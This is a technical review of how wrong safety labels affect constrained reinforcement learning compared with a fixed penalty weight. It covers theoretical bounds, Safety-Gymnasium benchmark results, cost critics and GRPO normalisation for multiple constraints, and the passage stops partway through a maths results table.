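The bound is a worst case, and λ* is well below it on the $\sqrt{J}$ frontier. But an algorithm that must work on any frontier has to allow for the worst case. For single-response episodes, the switching multiplier of Stradi and colleagues would be 50 with clean labels and 200 with 3% false alarms. If the labels contain those false alarms but the designer calculates the margin from clean labels, the multiplier stays at 50 and the guarantee no longer applies.

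Missed harms have the opposite effect. If the safest available policy does harm in 2% of cases, its true margin is 0.02 and the bound is 50. When labellers miss 40% of harms, the measured margin grows to 0.028 and the bound falls to 36, so the problem looks easier even though the labels are worse.

A small margin also makes learning slower, and no algorithm can avoid this if it has to keep violations very low. In *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2025) constructed two problems, each with a single state and one constraint. If an algorithm's strong violation grows more slowly than $\sqrt{K}$ in one of them, its regret in the other is at least of order $\sqrt{K}/\rho$, with a probability of nearly three quarters. Cutting the margin from 0.04 to 0.01 therefore quadruples this minimum regret, and it takes 16 times as many episodes to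 bring the average regret per episode back to its old level. A designer who can accept a violation of order $\sqrt{K}$ can avoid the dependence on $\rho$, and the same paper gives an algorithm that does this without needing a strictly safe policy.

False alarms can make the paper's algorithm for staying under the limit in every episode learn much more slowly, because it can try new policies less often. Before each episode, the algorithm chooses at random between a known safe policy and a new candidate. Suppose the limit is 0.04, the safe policy does no harm, and the algorithm's cautious estimate of the candidate's harm rate is 0.10. It can then try the candidate in 40% of episodes. With 3% false alarms, the safe policy appears to have a harm rate of 0.03 and the candidate's estimate rises to 0.127, so the algorithm can try the candidate in only about 10% of episodes.

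If labellers instead miss half of all harms, the estimate for a candidate with a true harm rate of 0.10 falls to 0.05, and the algorithm tries it in 80% of episodes. The true average harm rate is then 0.08, twice the limit, despite a theorem that guarantees safety in every episode with high probability.

Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, found the best possible rate for this kind of algorithm, up to logarithmic factors:

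$$\frac{\sqrt{K}}{\rho} + \frac{1}{m\rho},$$

where $m$ is the margin of the known safe policy. Their method first uses that policy to search for one with at least half the largest possible margin, which takes about $1/(m\rho)$ episodes, and then maximises reward. If the known policy is already the safest one, 3% false alarms with a 4% limit make the search term 16 times as large.

### Costs that change during training

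Labels can also get worse partway through training, for example when a sensor fails or a company hires new annotators. If costs can change arbitrarily from one episode to the next, no algorithm can guarantee both sublinear regret and sublinear violation, as Mannor and colleagues proved in 2009. Stradi, Lunghi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Non-Stationary Rewards and Constraints*, therefore measure how much they change. For a single constraint, the corruption is

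$$C = \min_{c}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\lVert c_k - c\rVert_1,$$

where $c_k$ lists the average recorded cost of every action in every state during episode $k$, and $c$ is the fixed list that fits all the episodes best. The paper calculates the same quantity for rewards and uses the larger of the two. Its algorithms keep both regret and strong violation to order $\sqrt{K} + C$, up to logarithmic factors.

Suppose a sensor should record a cost of 1 for one dangerous action, but reads 0 in 500 of 10,000 episodes. Then $C$ is 500 and $\sqrt{K}$ is 100, so corruption dominates the bound. If the sensor reads 0 in 9,500 episodes, $C$ is still 500, because the faulty reading now fits best and the 500 correct episodes count as corrupted. If it reads 0 in every episode, $C$ is zero. So $C$ measures inconsistency, and a constant labelling bias does not increase it.

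The paper also counts violations using each episode's recorded costs, as if the costs themselves had changed. If the true cost is fixed and is also the best-fitting one, the true excess is at most the recorded excess plus $C$, so the $\sqrt{K} + C$ guarantee also applies to true harm. It doesn't apply to true harm when most labels are wrong.

One of the paper's algorithms needs a guess at $C$. It widens the margin of error around each cost estimate to allow for that much corruption, then treats a policy as acceptable if the *lowest* plausible cost is within the limit. If the guess is too low, the violation bound doesn't get worse, but the algorithm may rule out the best policy and lose reward. If the guess $\hat C$ is too high, too many policies look acceptable and the violation bound rises to $\sqrt{K} + \hat C$. (The paper describes an overestimate as making the algorithm too conservative,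 but with respect to harm it makes it too lenient.)

To avoid relying on a single guess, the method runs about $\log_2 K$ copies of the algorithm (14 for 10,000 episodes), each with a guess twice as large as the last. A master algorithm learns which copy to follow and penalises estimated violations with a weight proportional to $1/\rho$. This restores the $\sqrt{K} + C$ rate.

In *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs*, Stradi, Kalupahana and colleagues (2026) study the simpler bandit problem, where the learner repeatedly picks one of several actions and there are no states. Here $C$ counts only changes in the constraints, and the rewards may change freely. If the learner sees the cost of every action after each round, violation is of order $\sqrt{K} + C$ and regret is of order $\sqrt{K} + C/\rho$, so a small margin $\rho$ multiplies the effect of corruption on reward.

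Safety labels usually cover only what the policy actually did, which makes the problem harder. The learner then has to try every action many times before it starts optimising. With $\sqrt{K}$ trials per action, regret rises to order $\sqrt{K} + C\sqrt{K}/\rho$. Longer exploration can lower the regret but adds violations. For $K = 10{,}000$ and $C = 50$, ignoring the margin, constants and logarithms, the bounds are:

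| Labels available | Trials per action | Regret | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | None needed | 150 | 150 |
| Chosen action only | 100 | 5,100 | 150 |
| Chosen action only | 1,000 | 1,500 | 1,050 |

Stradi and colleagues conjecture that some extra regret is unavoidable when the learner sees only the chosen action's cost, but they haven't proved it.

These bandit results use the margin from the worst round. If a fault makes the labeller flag every action in a single round, no strategy is strictly safe in that round and the theorems no longer apply, even though one bad round in 10,000 hardly changes $C$.

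### Does a single reward have better guarantees?

A learner with only one reward to maximise can keep regret to about $\sqrt{K}$ over $K$ episodes, even if an adversary changes the reward function in every episode, as long as the adversary commits to each change before the learner acts. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) cites several such results. Mannor and colleagues' impossibility theorem rules out the equivalent for constrained learning, where two totals have to stay low at once.

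The $\sqrt{K}$ applies to the recorded reward, which includes the wrong labels, so it does not by itself show that folding safety into the reward is better. Suppose the reward is task success minus $w$ times cost, and label errors distort the cost of any policy by at most $C$ in total. The learner's regret can then be up to $2wC$ higher when measured with the correct labels. If $w$ equals the λ* for clean labels and the range of return is 1, then $w$ is at most $1/\rho$. The extra regret is therefore at most $2C/\rho$, which is no larger in order than the $C/\rho$ in the constrained bandit result.

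The two bounds measure different things, however. The penalised learner's regret combines losses in reward and safety, so it is a poor measure of harm. At a weight of 0.2, the two-route robot's routes tie, so it can take the fast route in every episode and have no regret. The constrained theorems bound harm separately, but only as the labels record it.

Corruption can be worse when a system learns from a fixed dataset. Zhang and colleagues proved that if an attacker can replace a share $\varepsilon$ of the recorded steps, the worst-case loss of reward per episode is at least of order $nH\varepsilon$, where $n$ is the number of state-action pairs in a small problem. The attacker targets the pair with the fewest records. If there are 50 pairs with 2% of the data each, changing 1% of the data alters half the records for one pair and can shift its average reward by 0.5. The learner can't tell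 whether that action is really better or someone has tampered with the records, and more data doesn't help if the attacker still controls 1% of it.

The attack needs to change only the rewards, so it would work on a harm penalty inside the reward. It should work equally well on a separate cost, because a cost critic also estimates averages from the same records. Under either design, an attacker could relabel the few examples of a rare dangerous action as safe.

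Zhang and colleagues also proved that when the data don't cover every kind of behaviour, no algorithm can be robust without knowing $\varepsilon$. The constrained methods that run several guesses at once don't need to know $C$, but they learn from new episodes and can compare how the guesses perform. That isn't possible with a fixed dataset, so the constraint isn't what gives them this advantage.

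The theory therefore doesn't show which design leads to less true harm. False alarms shrink a constraint's Slater margin and can leave no policy that satisfies the constraint. A fixed penalty avoids this weakness, but it doesn't guarantee any limit on harm.

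## What do the robot-control benchmarks show?

Researchers can train a simulated robot on wrong safety labels and still measure how much harm it does, because a simulator can record the actual harm at every step separately from the labels. Few have done so. Most benchmark studies give the learner correct labels, so they show only how accurately each design meets its target when the labels are correct.

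### A tuned weight against an adjusted multiplier

Spoor and colleagues compared the designs on eight tasks from Safety-Gymnasium. In the four navigation tasks, a small wheeled robot circles an area, reaches goals, presses buttons or pushes a box while avoiding hazards. In the four running tasks, a simulated body with legs runs as fast as it can without breaking a speed limit. Each task had two cost limits, 10 and 25 for navigation and 25 and 400 for running, which makes 16 settings. In each setting, the researchers trained robots with a fixed weight, with the plain dual update and with PID control of the multiplier. They did ten runs per method and averaged the cost over the last 5% of training.

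The fixed weight had a head start. To choose it, the researchers used their sweep of 25 weights per task and looked for the weight at which the smoothed cost curve crossed the limit. With ten runs per weight, the sweep took 2,000 of the study's 2,480 runs, at about 23 processor-core hours per run. The fixed weights still missed their targets by more than the plain dual update did:

| Method | Settings with mean cost over the limit | Lowest mean cost, as a share of the limit | Highest mean cost, as a share of the limit |
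|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weight | 7 of 16 | 2% | 127% |
| Plain dual update | 4 of 16 | 78% | 111% |
| PID control | 7 of 16 | 41% | 275% |

With the fixed weight, costs missed the limit in both directions. In six settings the mean cost was less than half the limit, which can reduce reward unnecessarily. On the four-legged Ant with a cost limit of 25, the fixed weight had a mean cost of 0.5 and a mean return of −2,602. The standard deviation of return between runs was 6,697, so some runs must have failed badly. On the same task, the dual update had a return of 3,387 and a cost of 27.8.

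Two settings show how much the ranking can change (the figures after ± are standard deviations between runs):

| Task and limit | Method | Return | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointCircle1, limit 25 | Fixed weight | 45.2 ± 1.1 | 4.8 ± 3.9 |
| | Plain dual update | 41.8 ± 10.3 | 19.9 ± 7.7 |
| | PID control | 46.1 ± 1.0 | 23.4 ± 6.6 |
| AntVelocity, limit 400 | Fixed weight | 4,023 ± 982 | 506 ± 296 |
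| | Plain dual update | 2,727 ± 1,055 | 323 ± 163 |
| | PID control | 2,204 ± 4,392 | 377 ± 132 |

On PointCircle1, the fixed weight got almost as much reward as PID control, with about a fifth of the safety cost. On AntVelocity, it got the most reward but exceeded the safety-cost limit by a quarter. The dual update met both limits on average, but individual runs varied widely. If the safety costs of those runs follow a bell curve, about one run in four would exceed the limit on PointCircle1 and about one in three on AntVelocity.

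When Ant's limit rose from 25 to 400, the dual update's return fell from 3,387 to 2,727. A looser limit cannot lower the best obtainable reward, so unstable training evidently reduced the return by more than the looser limit could have added.

PID control's worst result was on PointGoal1, where its mean cost was 27.5 against a limit of 10. This may be due more to the settings than to the method. The integral gain was only 0.0001, and a run has 1,750 updates if the multiplier changes once per batch of 20,000 steps. An excess cost of 17 throughout training would then raise the multiplier by about 3, from its starting value of 1 to about 4. The right weight according to the sweep was 4.67, so the multiplier may still have been rising when training ended. Spoor and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one PID setting, which had no derivative term.

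### How much a small change in the weight matters

The weights from the sweep ranged from 0.07 to 7.95. According to the smoothed curve for PointCircle1, lowering the weight from 1.07 to 0.80 would raise the cost from 10 to 25. When the researchers trained new robots at those two weights, the costs were 3.9 and 4.8. They attribute the error to smoothing. A sudden jump in cost between neighbouring weights could have caused it, because smoothing would turn the jump into a gentle slope.

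The measured frontiers differ in shape as well as scale. On PointCircle1, the frontier is steep up to a cost of about 20 and then nearly flat, so tightening the cost limit from 150 to 100 would lose little reward, while tightening it from 20 to 10 would lose a lot. PointButton1 has a nearly straight frontier. The frontier for Hopper, a one-legged robot, is steep up to a cost of about 25, flatter up to about 300, and then steep again. A frontier of optimal policies can't become steeper as cost rises, so the shape of Hopper's frontier must come from imperfect training, the limits of the network or smoothing.

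When labels miss some harms, a fixed penalty gets weaker, and the shape of the frontier affects how much more harm follows. On a straight frontier like PointButton1's, a slightly weaker penalty can lead to much more harm, so a constraint should lose less safety. Near the bend in PointCircle1's frontier, extra harm soon adds little reward, so a fixed penalty may hold up better.

Spoor and colleagues' training code complicates this prediction because it rescales the cost's effect on each policy update so that, at a weight of 1, cost and reward have equal influence. The penalty per unit of cost can therefore change even when the weight is fixed. Suppose sensors miss 40% of unsafe steps at random. This would reduce the cost's influence to 60% of its proper size, but the rescaling would restore it, apart from sampling noise. A robot with a fixed weight would then behave almost as if the labels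 were correct, while a robot with a limit of 25 would still settle at a true cost of about 42. Which design handles the same label errors better could therefore depend on whether the code includes this rescaling.

The frontiers also depend on the learning algorithm. Spoor and colleagues mainly used PPO, a standard method that limits how far each update can change the policy. They also ran a small trial of another method, SAC, on PointCircle1. Its frontier had a different shape, and its trade-off was worse than PPO's.

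### Violations during training

An average over the end of training doesn't show how costs vary from episode to episode during training. OmniSafe's *Case Study*, in the documentation for the software library that Spoor and colleagues used, plots episode costs throughout training on four tasks. PPO with the plain dual update earned high rewards, but its costs fluctuated widely and had the largest extremes. PID control made those extremes much smaller. P3O, which replaces the multiplier with a fixed penalty on cost above the limit, earned slightly less reward than the plain dual update, and its costs fluctuated less.

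The plots leave out any episode more than three standard deviations from the mean, so they understate the worst violations. They don't contradict Spoor and colleagues' results, because a method can have a good average cost and still produce many bad episodes.

Other end-of-training averages also favour PID control. *TraCeS* reports results for both kinds of multiplier trained on true costs, as a reference for its own method. With a limit of 25, mean cost exceeded the limit on 5 of 12 tasks under the plain dual update and on one under PID control. Changing the update rule can therefore substantially change the number of violations even when every label is correct. An experiment on label errors has to keep that rule fixed, or the effects of a badly tuned multiplier may look like sensitivity to wrong labels.

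### Learning the cost from coarse labels

Outside a simulator, people may be able to judge a whole episode but not every step. *TraCeS* learns from an annotator who marks all or the first part of an episode as acceptable or unacceptable. A network assigns each step a factor between 0 and 1, and the product of the factors is the predicted probability that the episode is still acceptable. The cost of a step is the negative logarithm of its factor. For example, a step that halves the probability from 0.90 to 0.45 has a cost of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$.

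The designer then requires at least 90% of episodes to be acceptable. In terms of the learned cost, this becomes

$$\text{average total cost} \le -\ln 0.9 \approx 0.105,$$

and PPO with a Lagrange multiplier can train the policy in the usual way. The logarithm makes this limit slightly stricter than the 90% requirement.

In the tests, an episode was acceptable if its true cost was at most 25, but the learner had no access to the costs or this limit. With correct labels, the mean true cost was below 25 on all 12 tasks, ranging from 11.3 to 24.7. The plain dual update did worse with the true costs, but the two methods had different targets, and keeping 90% of episodes under 25 is usually harder than keeping the average under 25. Robots trained by *TraCeS* also earned less reward on 11 of the 12 tasks.

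The choice of cost model had a large effect. With only 1,000 labelled episodes per run, *TraCeS* kept its mean true cost below 25 on all 12 tasks, while a simpler cost network with the same number of labels exceeded 25 on ten of them. On Hopper, the mean cost was 18 for *TraCeS* and 487 for the simpler network.

The researchers report that *TraCeS* also holds up under moderate-to-high label noise. The 90% target may help explain this. If labels flip at random in both directions, annotators mark even a perfectly safe episode acceptable only 90% of the time when 10% of labels are wrong, and 80% of the time when 20% are. At the 20% error rate, a network that fits those labels would predict that no policy can reach the target, so λ would keep rising and push the policy towards caution, as false alarms do.

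### Correct labels, wrong costs

A cost model can also be consistently biased even when every label is correct. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, assumed that the comparisons between pairs of episodes and the safe/unsafe label for each episode were all correct. A standard preference model learns to assign higher costs to unsafe episodes and costs below zero to safe ones. But a constraint depends on the average cost, and the model's estimate of that average can be wrong even if it ranks every episode correctly.

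This happens because one collision often leads to others, so a few episodes have very high costs. Suppose nine episodes have a true cost of 10 and one has a cost of 200. The average is 29, above a limit of 25. A model that scores the nine safe episodes at −1 and the unsafe one at +3 ranks and classifies all ten correctly, but its average score is −0.6, so the policy appears to meet the learned limit of zero.

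The researchers' own method, PbCRL, pushes the predicted cost of unsafe episodes further above zero. They compared it with the standard preference model and with RLSF, an earlier method that learns a yes/no cost for each step from feedback on segments of behaviour. All three methods use a constraint, so the table shows what different errors in the learned cost do to the same design:

| Task | Limit | True costs supplied | Standard preference model | RLSF | PbCRL |
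|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5 | 4.8 | 5.6 | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Walker2d | 5 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 3.7 | 4.6 |
| Humanoid | 5 | 5.0 | 5.9 | 4.1 | 4.9 |
| Goal | 20 | 20.7 | 27.0 | 8.2 | 18.5 |
| Push | 35 | 36.2 | 41.9 | 20.1 | 34.9 |
| Button | 40 | 38.3 | 50.8 | 4.3 | 37.5 |

The standard model exceeded the limit on five of the six tasks. On Goal, its true cost was 27.0, about what a perfect learner would reach if sensors missed 26% of unsafe steps. RLSF probably overestimated cost, and its results resemble those of a constraint with many false alarms. It stayed within every limit, but its return was negative on Button and 5.8 on Goal, where the robot trained on true costs got 23.5.

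These results fit the prediction that underestimated costs loosen a constraint and overestimated costs make it needlessly strict. They don't show whether a fixed penalty would have done better with the same cost models, because Li and colleagues didn't train a policy with one.

PbCRL also collects new labels during training and adjusts its cost model until the predicted share of unsafe episodes matches the labelled share. Without this second stage, the true cost rose from 18.5 to 22.7 on Goal and from 34.9 to 37.5 on Push, above the limit in both cases. If annotators missed some of the harm, though, PbCRL would adjust its cost model to match their mistaken share.

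### A separate cost against a single learned reward

*OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026) tested how label noise affects two methods, one with a separate cost and one with a single learned reward. Both learned from recorded behaviour without numerical rewards or costs. One set of recordings contained successful episodes ranging from safe to very unsafe. A much smaller set contained 50 successful episodes with high costs, labelled "non-preferred".

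OSIL trains a cost model to score the non-preferred episodes above the rest. The policy then imitates the larger set, while a penalty discourages actions with a high predicted long-term cost. The penalty weight rises when the policy's actions have a higher predicted cost than the recorded ones and falls when they have a lower one. The method starts from a constrained problem, but its final training rule contains no numerical limit, so it is closer to a penalty with an adaptive weight.

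The competing method, preference-based policy learning (PPL), learns one reward that assigns higher values to the larger set than to the non-preferred episodes. It uses that reward to decide which recorded actions to imitate most strongly. With clean labels, PPL's policies were safer than those from plain imitation but less safe than OSIL's.

To add noise, Burnwal and colleagues replaced 20% of the non-preferred episodes in a task called Point-Circle2 with random ones from the larger set. OSIL still outperformed PPL and the other methods. In a second test, they trained OSIL with 0%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the non-preferred episodes replaced, and its performance declined as the noise increased. The paper plots these results on a normalised scale and doesn't list the true costs.

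This noise was relatively mild. The original non-preferred episodes had a mean cost of 248, compared with 130 for the larger set. Replacing 20% of them lowers the expected mean to about 224, and replacing 50% lowers it to about 189, so episodes labeled "non-preferred" would still have a higher cost on average than the larger set. Some of the replacements would also have been unsafe, and therefore correctly labeled.

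The comparison favours a separate cost, but the two methods also differ in other ways. OSIL has a critic that predicts long-term cost, while PPL weights each recorded action by its immediate learned reward. OSIL's cost network also learns to represent nearby steps of an episode similarly, and removing that feature made its policies less safe on most tasks. We can't tell how much of OSIL's advantage comes from keeping cost separate without comparing versions that share these components.

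Burnwal and colleagues also compared OSIL's adaptive weight with fixed weights on Point-Circle2. The adaptive version learned policies with lower costs, although it was also sensitive to its settings. They used clean labels, so the test doesn't show which version handles label errors better.

### When a wrong reward does little harm

Some robots behave safely even when the reward is completely wrong. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Li, Misra and colleagues trained about 16,000 agents on fixed datasets, using five algorithms and dozens of robot tasks. For many of the agents, they replaced every reward with zero, a random number between 0 and 1, or the negative of the true reward. On several Hopper datasets, agents trained with these rewards stayed upright longer than the policies that had produced the data. A few earned more true reward than agents trained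 with the correct rewards.

The explanation has two parts, and the first is pessimism. A learner that can't try new actions has no evidence of what happens outside its data, so many offline algorithms treat unfamiliar actions as leading to bad outcomes. This steers the learner towards behaviour that will keep it in familiar situations.

The second part is a bias in the data. Hopper's recordings end when the robot falls, so they contain nothing from after a fall. A pessimistic learner favors staying in familiar situations for a long time, which requires keeping the robot upright. In a small grid example, the data also ended whenever the agent touched lava. A pessimistic learner avoided the lava with all three wrong rewards, while an agent that imitated the recorded actions failed.

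Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic learner approximately solves a constrained problem, even though its designer specified only a reward. In that problem, any state and action outside the data has an implicit cost of 1, everything else has a cost of 0, and the cost limit is zero. Safety therefore comes from a constraint that doesn't depend on the reward labels. The researchers also removed the steps marked as terminal from the Hopper and Walker2d data when they corrupted the rewards, but the recordings still stopped at a fall, which works like a correct safety label.

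This protection is weaker when the data contain many ways to survive, not all of them good. On datasets that combined the behaviour of many policies, agents with wrong rewards generally did worse than those with the true reward, so more varied data can make a robot more sensitive to reward errors. In HalfCheetah, every recorded episode lasts 1,000 steps, so long episodes aren't a sign of good behaviour, and agents with wrong rewards mostly did no better than the policies in the data.

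The results also depend on the algorithm. CQL, one of the five, failed almost completely with wrong rewards on the two-legged Walker2d, while provably pessimistic algorithms did better. Staying close to the recordings is also unsafe if they consist mostly of unsafe behaviour. For example, it would not stop a warehouse robot from passing too close to people if the recorded drivers routinely did so.

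The researchers also tested ordinary reward-maximising algorithms on recorded Safety-Gymnasium data after deleting every step with a non-zero cost. The resulting policies had low costs on most tasks, except those that involved circling, and performed about as well as the best specialised safe methods.

That approach depends on correct cost labels. Suppose 10% of the recorded steps are unsafe and the labels miss 40% of them. After the steps labelled unsafe are deleted, about 4% of the remaining steps are still unsafe, and the learner will treat them as familiar. False alarms are less dangerous because they remove safe examples, but enough of them could delete every recording of a useful manoeuvre.

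### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have corrupted the same cost labels under both designs and then measured the true cost. OSIL comes closest, but it has no numerical limit and differs from its single-reward competitor in several components.

The experiment would take about a fifth of the computing time that Spoor and colleagues used for their study. Eight tasks, two designs, three labelling conditions and ten runs of each combination would make 480 runs, or about 11,000 core-hours at the rate they report. The labelling conditions could be clean labels, 40% missed harms and 1% false alarms. In a 1,000-step episode, 1% false alarms would make a limit of 25 act like a limit of about 15, and 3% would make the limit impossible to meet.

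Fixed weights often miss their targets, so the simplest way to match the two designs on clean labels is to train the fixed-weight robot first and use its measured cost as the constrained robot's limit. The two robots should also have the same networks.

Small label errors would be hard to study with only ten runs. On PointCircle1, the dual update's cost had a standard deviation of 7.7 between runs, so the difference between two ten-run averages has a standard error of about 3.5. A change would have to be about 7 or more to be clearly distinguishable from chance. Under a limit of 25, missing 20% of unsafe steps should add about 6 to the true cost, which is below that threshold, while missing 40% should add about 17.

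The researchers would also need to run the fixed-weight robots with and without the rescaling that Spoor and colleagues used, because the rescaling could cancel the effect of missed harms.

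## Does it matter where in the learner reward and cost are combined?

A system that gives cost its own limit still has only one policy to update, so it has to combine reward and cost somewhere. It can train one critic on reward minus λ times cost, or train two critics and combine their predictions. Many methods also normalise their scores (rescale them to a standard size), and they can combine reward and cost before or after that step. The same choices apply to a fixed-penalty system, with $w$ in place of λ.

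### One critic or two

Suppose that, from its current position, a robot can expect to earn a reward of 10 and take 4 unsafe steps. With λ at 0.5, a mixed critic learns $10 - 0.5 \times 4 = 8$. If λ then rises to 1, the correct value is 6, but the critic keeps predicting 8 until it has learned from enough new data. Separate reward and cost critics predict 10 and 4 whatever λ is, so the system can calculate the new value immediately.

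*Why Dedicated Critics* (presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026) proves that this drifting target biases a mixed critic and that separate critics avoid the bias. In its simulations of a power system with several constraints, the version with separate critics met the constraints, but the one with a mixed critic did not.

A mixed critic lags behind λ, so it penalizes harm too little while λ is rising and too much while λ is falling. This lag also makes λ oscillate more. In the undamped model of the two-route robot, a lag of two updates makes its swings grow by more than 80% per cycle.

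If false alarms make the limit impossible to meet, λ keeps rising and the mixed critic always lags behind it. For the robot whose λ rose by 0.175 per update, a lag of two updates would leave the critic's penalty weight 0.35 too low. That error is 35% of λ when λ is 1, but only 2% when λ reaches 17.5.

An out-of-date critic biases the updates when the algorithm uses the critic's prediction in place of the recorded rewards and costs for the rest of the episode. Some algorithms instead add up the recorded rewards and costs to the end of the episode and subtract the critic's prediction only as a baseline. For these, an out-of-date critic makes the updates noisier but doesn't bias them. The fixed-penalty design avoids the problem because $w$ is constant, so changes in $w$ can't make a mixed critic out of date.

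Safe reinforcement learning usually uses separate critics for reward and cost, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The critics can share a network. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* uses one network with two outputs, and both estimates remain valid when the multiplier changes. *Constraints as Rewards* (2025) handles the critic's changing target differently, by predicting the whole distribution of future values instead of only the average.

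Separate critics may also help when no multiplier is changing. In *Critic Architecture Matters*, Yardımcı (2026) trained a simulated humanoid robot to walk and reach for targets. While standing, the robot made a valid reach in 53.8% of attempts with one critic for both skills and 65.2% with two critics. Yardımcı suggests that the walking reward dominated the shared critic early in training. The evidence is thin because each design had only one training run, the arm controller had 12 outputs in one design and 5 in the other, and the task had no safety constraint.

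### The weakness of a separate cost critic

A cost critic often has little training signal. In *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control* (2026), for example, one constraint applies only at the last step of an episode, so a critic would have to propagate that signal back through every earlier step.

Once a policy is fairly safe, most of the "unsafe" labels that a cost critic learns from can be false alarms. A mixed critic trains on the same labels, so merging adds no information about harm. But a mixed critic can also learn useful features of the task from the reward, while a separate cost network learns only from the cost.

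One response is to overestimate cost on purpose. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) trains the critic to predict higher costs for actions the current policy would choose and lower costs for actions in the recorded data. This guards against underestimating danger, but it can also shrink the differences in predicted cost between safe and unsafe actions. The policy uses those differences to learn how to reduce cost.

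In *Safe But Not Sorry*, Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2026) tried to limit the overestimation to places where it helps. Their Uncertain Safety Critic measures how much a small change in each recorded example would shift the critic's parameters. A large shift means that the prediction for that example is uncertain. The critic raises cost estimates most where uncertainty is high and the predicted cost is above average. It also moves the most uncertain predictions towards those for similar examples with low uncertainty.

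Three critics were compared on CarGoal2, a task in which a simulated car drives to a goal past hazards. The gradient error is the mean squared difference between the slopes of the predicted and true cost maps.

| Cost critic | Gradient error | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.58 | 7.54 | 5.65 |
| Conservative | 1.95 | 8.65 | 5.28 |
| Uncertainty-aware | 0.10 | 8.84 | 5.05 |

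The uncertainty-aware critic reduced the gradient error by 83% compared with the standard critic, but the car's cost fell by only 11%. The conservative critic had by far the worst gradients, yet its car was safer than the standard critic's and earned more reward. Gradient error therefore predicts poorly how safe the policy will be. On another task, CarButton1, the uncertainty-aware version had about the same cost as the standard critic (6.01 versus 5.96) but earned more reward. An agent trained without a safety critic had a cost of 9.50.

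These tests used correct costs from the simulators. With wrong labels, borrowing predictions from similar examples could help or hurt. It would smooth out an isolated false alarm, but could also smooth out the one correct label in a dangerous area where sensors missed the other harms.

### Normalising before or after merging

Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common way of training language models, doesn't use a critic. For each prompt, the model writes a group of responses, often eight or sixteen. GRPO scores each response by taking its reward, subtracting the group's average, and dividing by the group's standard deviation, here called the spread. Training then makes responses with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. As El Mansouri and colleagues explain, dividing by the spread keeps the updates at a steady size by giving less weight to prompts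 where rewards vary a lot and more to those where they vary little. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits this division.

When there is both a reward and a cost, *mixed normalisation* subtracts λ times the cost from the reward, then normalises the result. *Separate normalisation* normalises the reward and cost individually before combining them. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) works out how the order of these steps affects the multipliers.

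Take a reward $R$ and two costs, $C_1$ and $C_2$, with spreads $\sigma_R$, $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ in the group. Let $Z$ stand for each quantity after normalising it on its own. The mixed signal is $S = R - \lambda_1 C_1 - \lambda_2 C_2$, and normalising it gives

$$\frac{S-\bar S}{\sigma_S} = \frac{\sigma_R}{\sigma_S}Z_R - \frac{\lambda_1\sigma_1}{\sigma_S}Z_1 - \frac{\lambda_2\sigma_2}{\sigma_S}Z_2.$$

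If the three are uncorrelated, the shared spread is

$$\sigma_S = \sqrt{\sigma_R^2 + \lambda_1^2\sigma_1^2 + \lambda_2^2\sigma_2^2}.$$

Both multipliers are inside $\sigma_S$, and $\sigma_S$ divides every term. Changing one multiplier therefore changes the weight on everything else. With all three spreads equal to 1:

| Normalisation | λ₁ | λ₂ | Weight on reward | Weight on cost 1 | Weight on cost 2 |
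|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 1 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Mixed | 3 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Separate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Separate | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Under mixed normalisation, tripling $\lambda_1$ raises the first penalty by only 57% and nearly halves the second, whose multiplier hasn't moved.

Separate normalisation is no more faithful to the original Lagrangian than mixed normalisation, because it changes the amount of reward that offsets one unit of cost from λ to $\lambda\sigma_R/\sigma_C$. Mixed normalisation keeps that amount at λ within a group, since it divides everything in the group by the same number, but it gives less weight to groups with a large $\sigma_S$. Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that their method no longer follows the original Lagrangian exactly, and they defend it by arguing that it trains more stably.

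The first test was a small grid in which an agent had to reach a goal, avoid lava and keep its battery charged. Each constraint allowed a violation rate of 1%. With mixed normalisation, both violation rates fell almost to zero early in training and stayed there, even though the multipliers were small. With separate normalisation, the rates rose towards the limit, and results varied less across five runs. The mixed version was therefore safer than required, but it left unused an allowance for violations that the agent could have used to reach more goals.

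The second test was a driving benchmark. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model to plan routes, with limits on collisions, leaving the drivable area and driving in the wrong direction. For fixed weights, the table uses whichever of two hand-picked sets did better with separate normalisation, and it uses that same set for mixed normalisation.

| Method | Overall score, real scenes | Overall score, synthetic scenes | Stayed in drivable area, real scenes |
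|---|---|---|---|
| Model before this training | 0.651 | 0.444 | 78.9% |
| Fixed weights, mixed | 0.463 | 0.350 | 64.3% |
| Fixed weights, separate | 0.623 | 0.385 | 76.5% |
| Constrained, mixed | 0.743 | 0.436 | 88.7% |
| Constrained, separate | 0.774 | 0.516 | 92.8% |
| Constrained, PPO with a critic | 0.737 | 0.536 | 89.1% |

Separate normalisation did better with and without a constraint, but adding the constraint made a larger difference than changing the normalisation. Fixed weights left the model worse than when it started, but the researchers tried only two sets, and a proper search might have found better ones. None of the constrained methods reached the 99% target for staying in the drivable area. PPO, which uses a critic, had the best score on the harder synthetic scenes and the fewest collisions on both kinds of scene, so GRPO with separate normalisation wasn't the safest option.

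In the third test, language models answered school maths problems. The reward favoured short answers, and correctness was one of three constraints. GDPO, an earlier method, normalises each signal separately but sets no limits.

| Method | Correct, 1.5B model | Correct, 3B model | Correct, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
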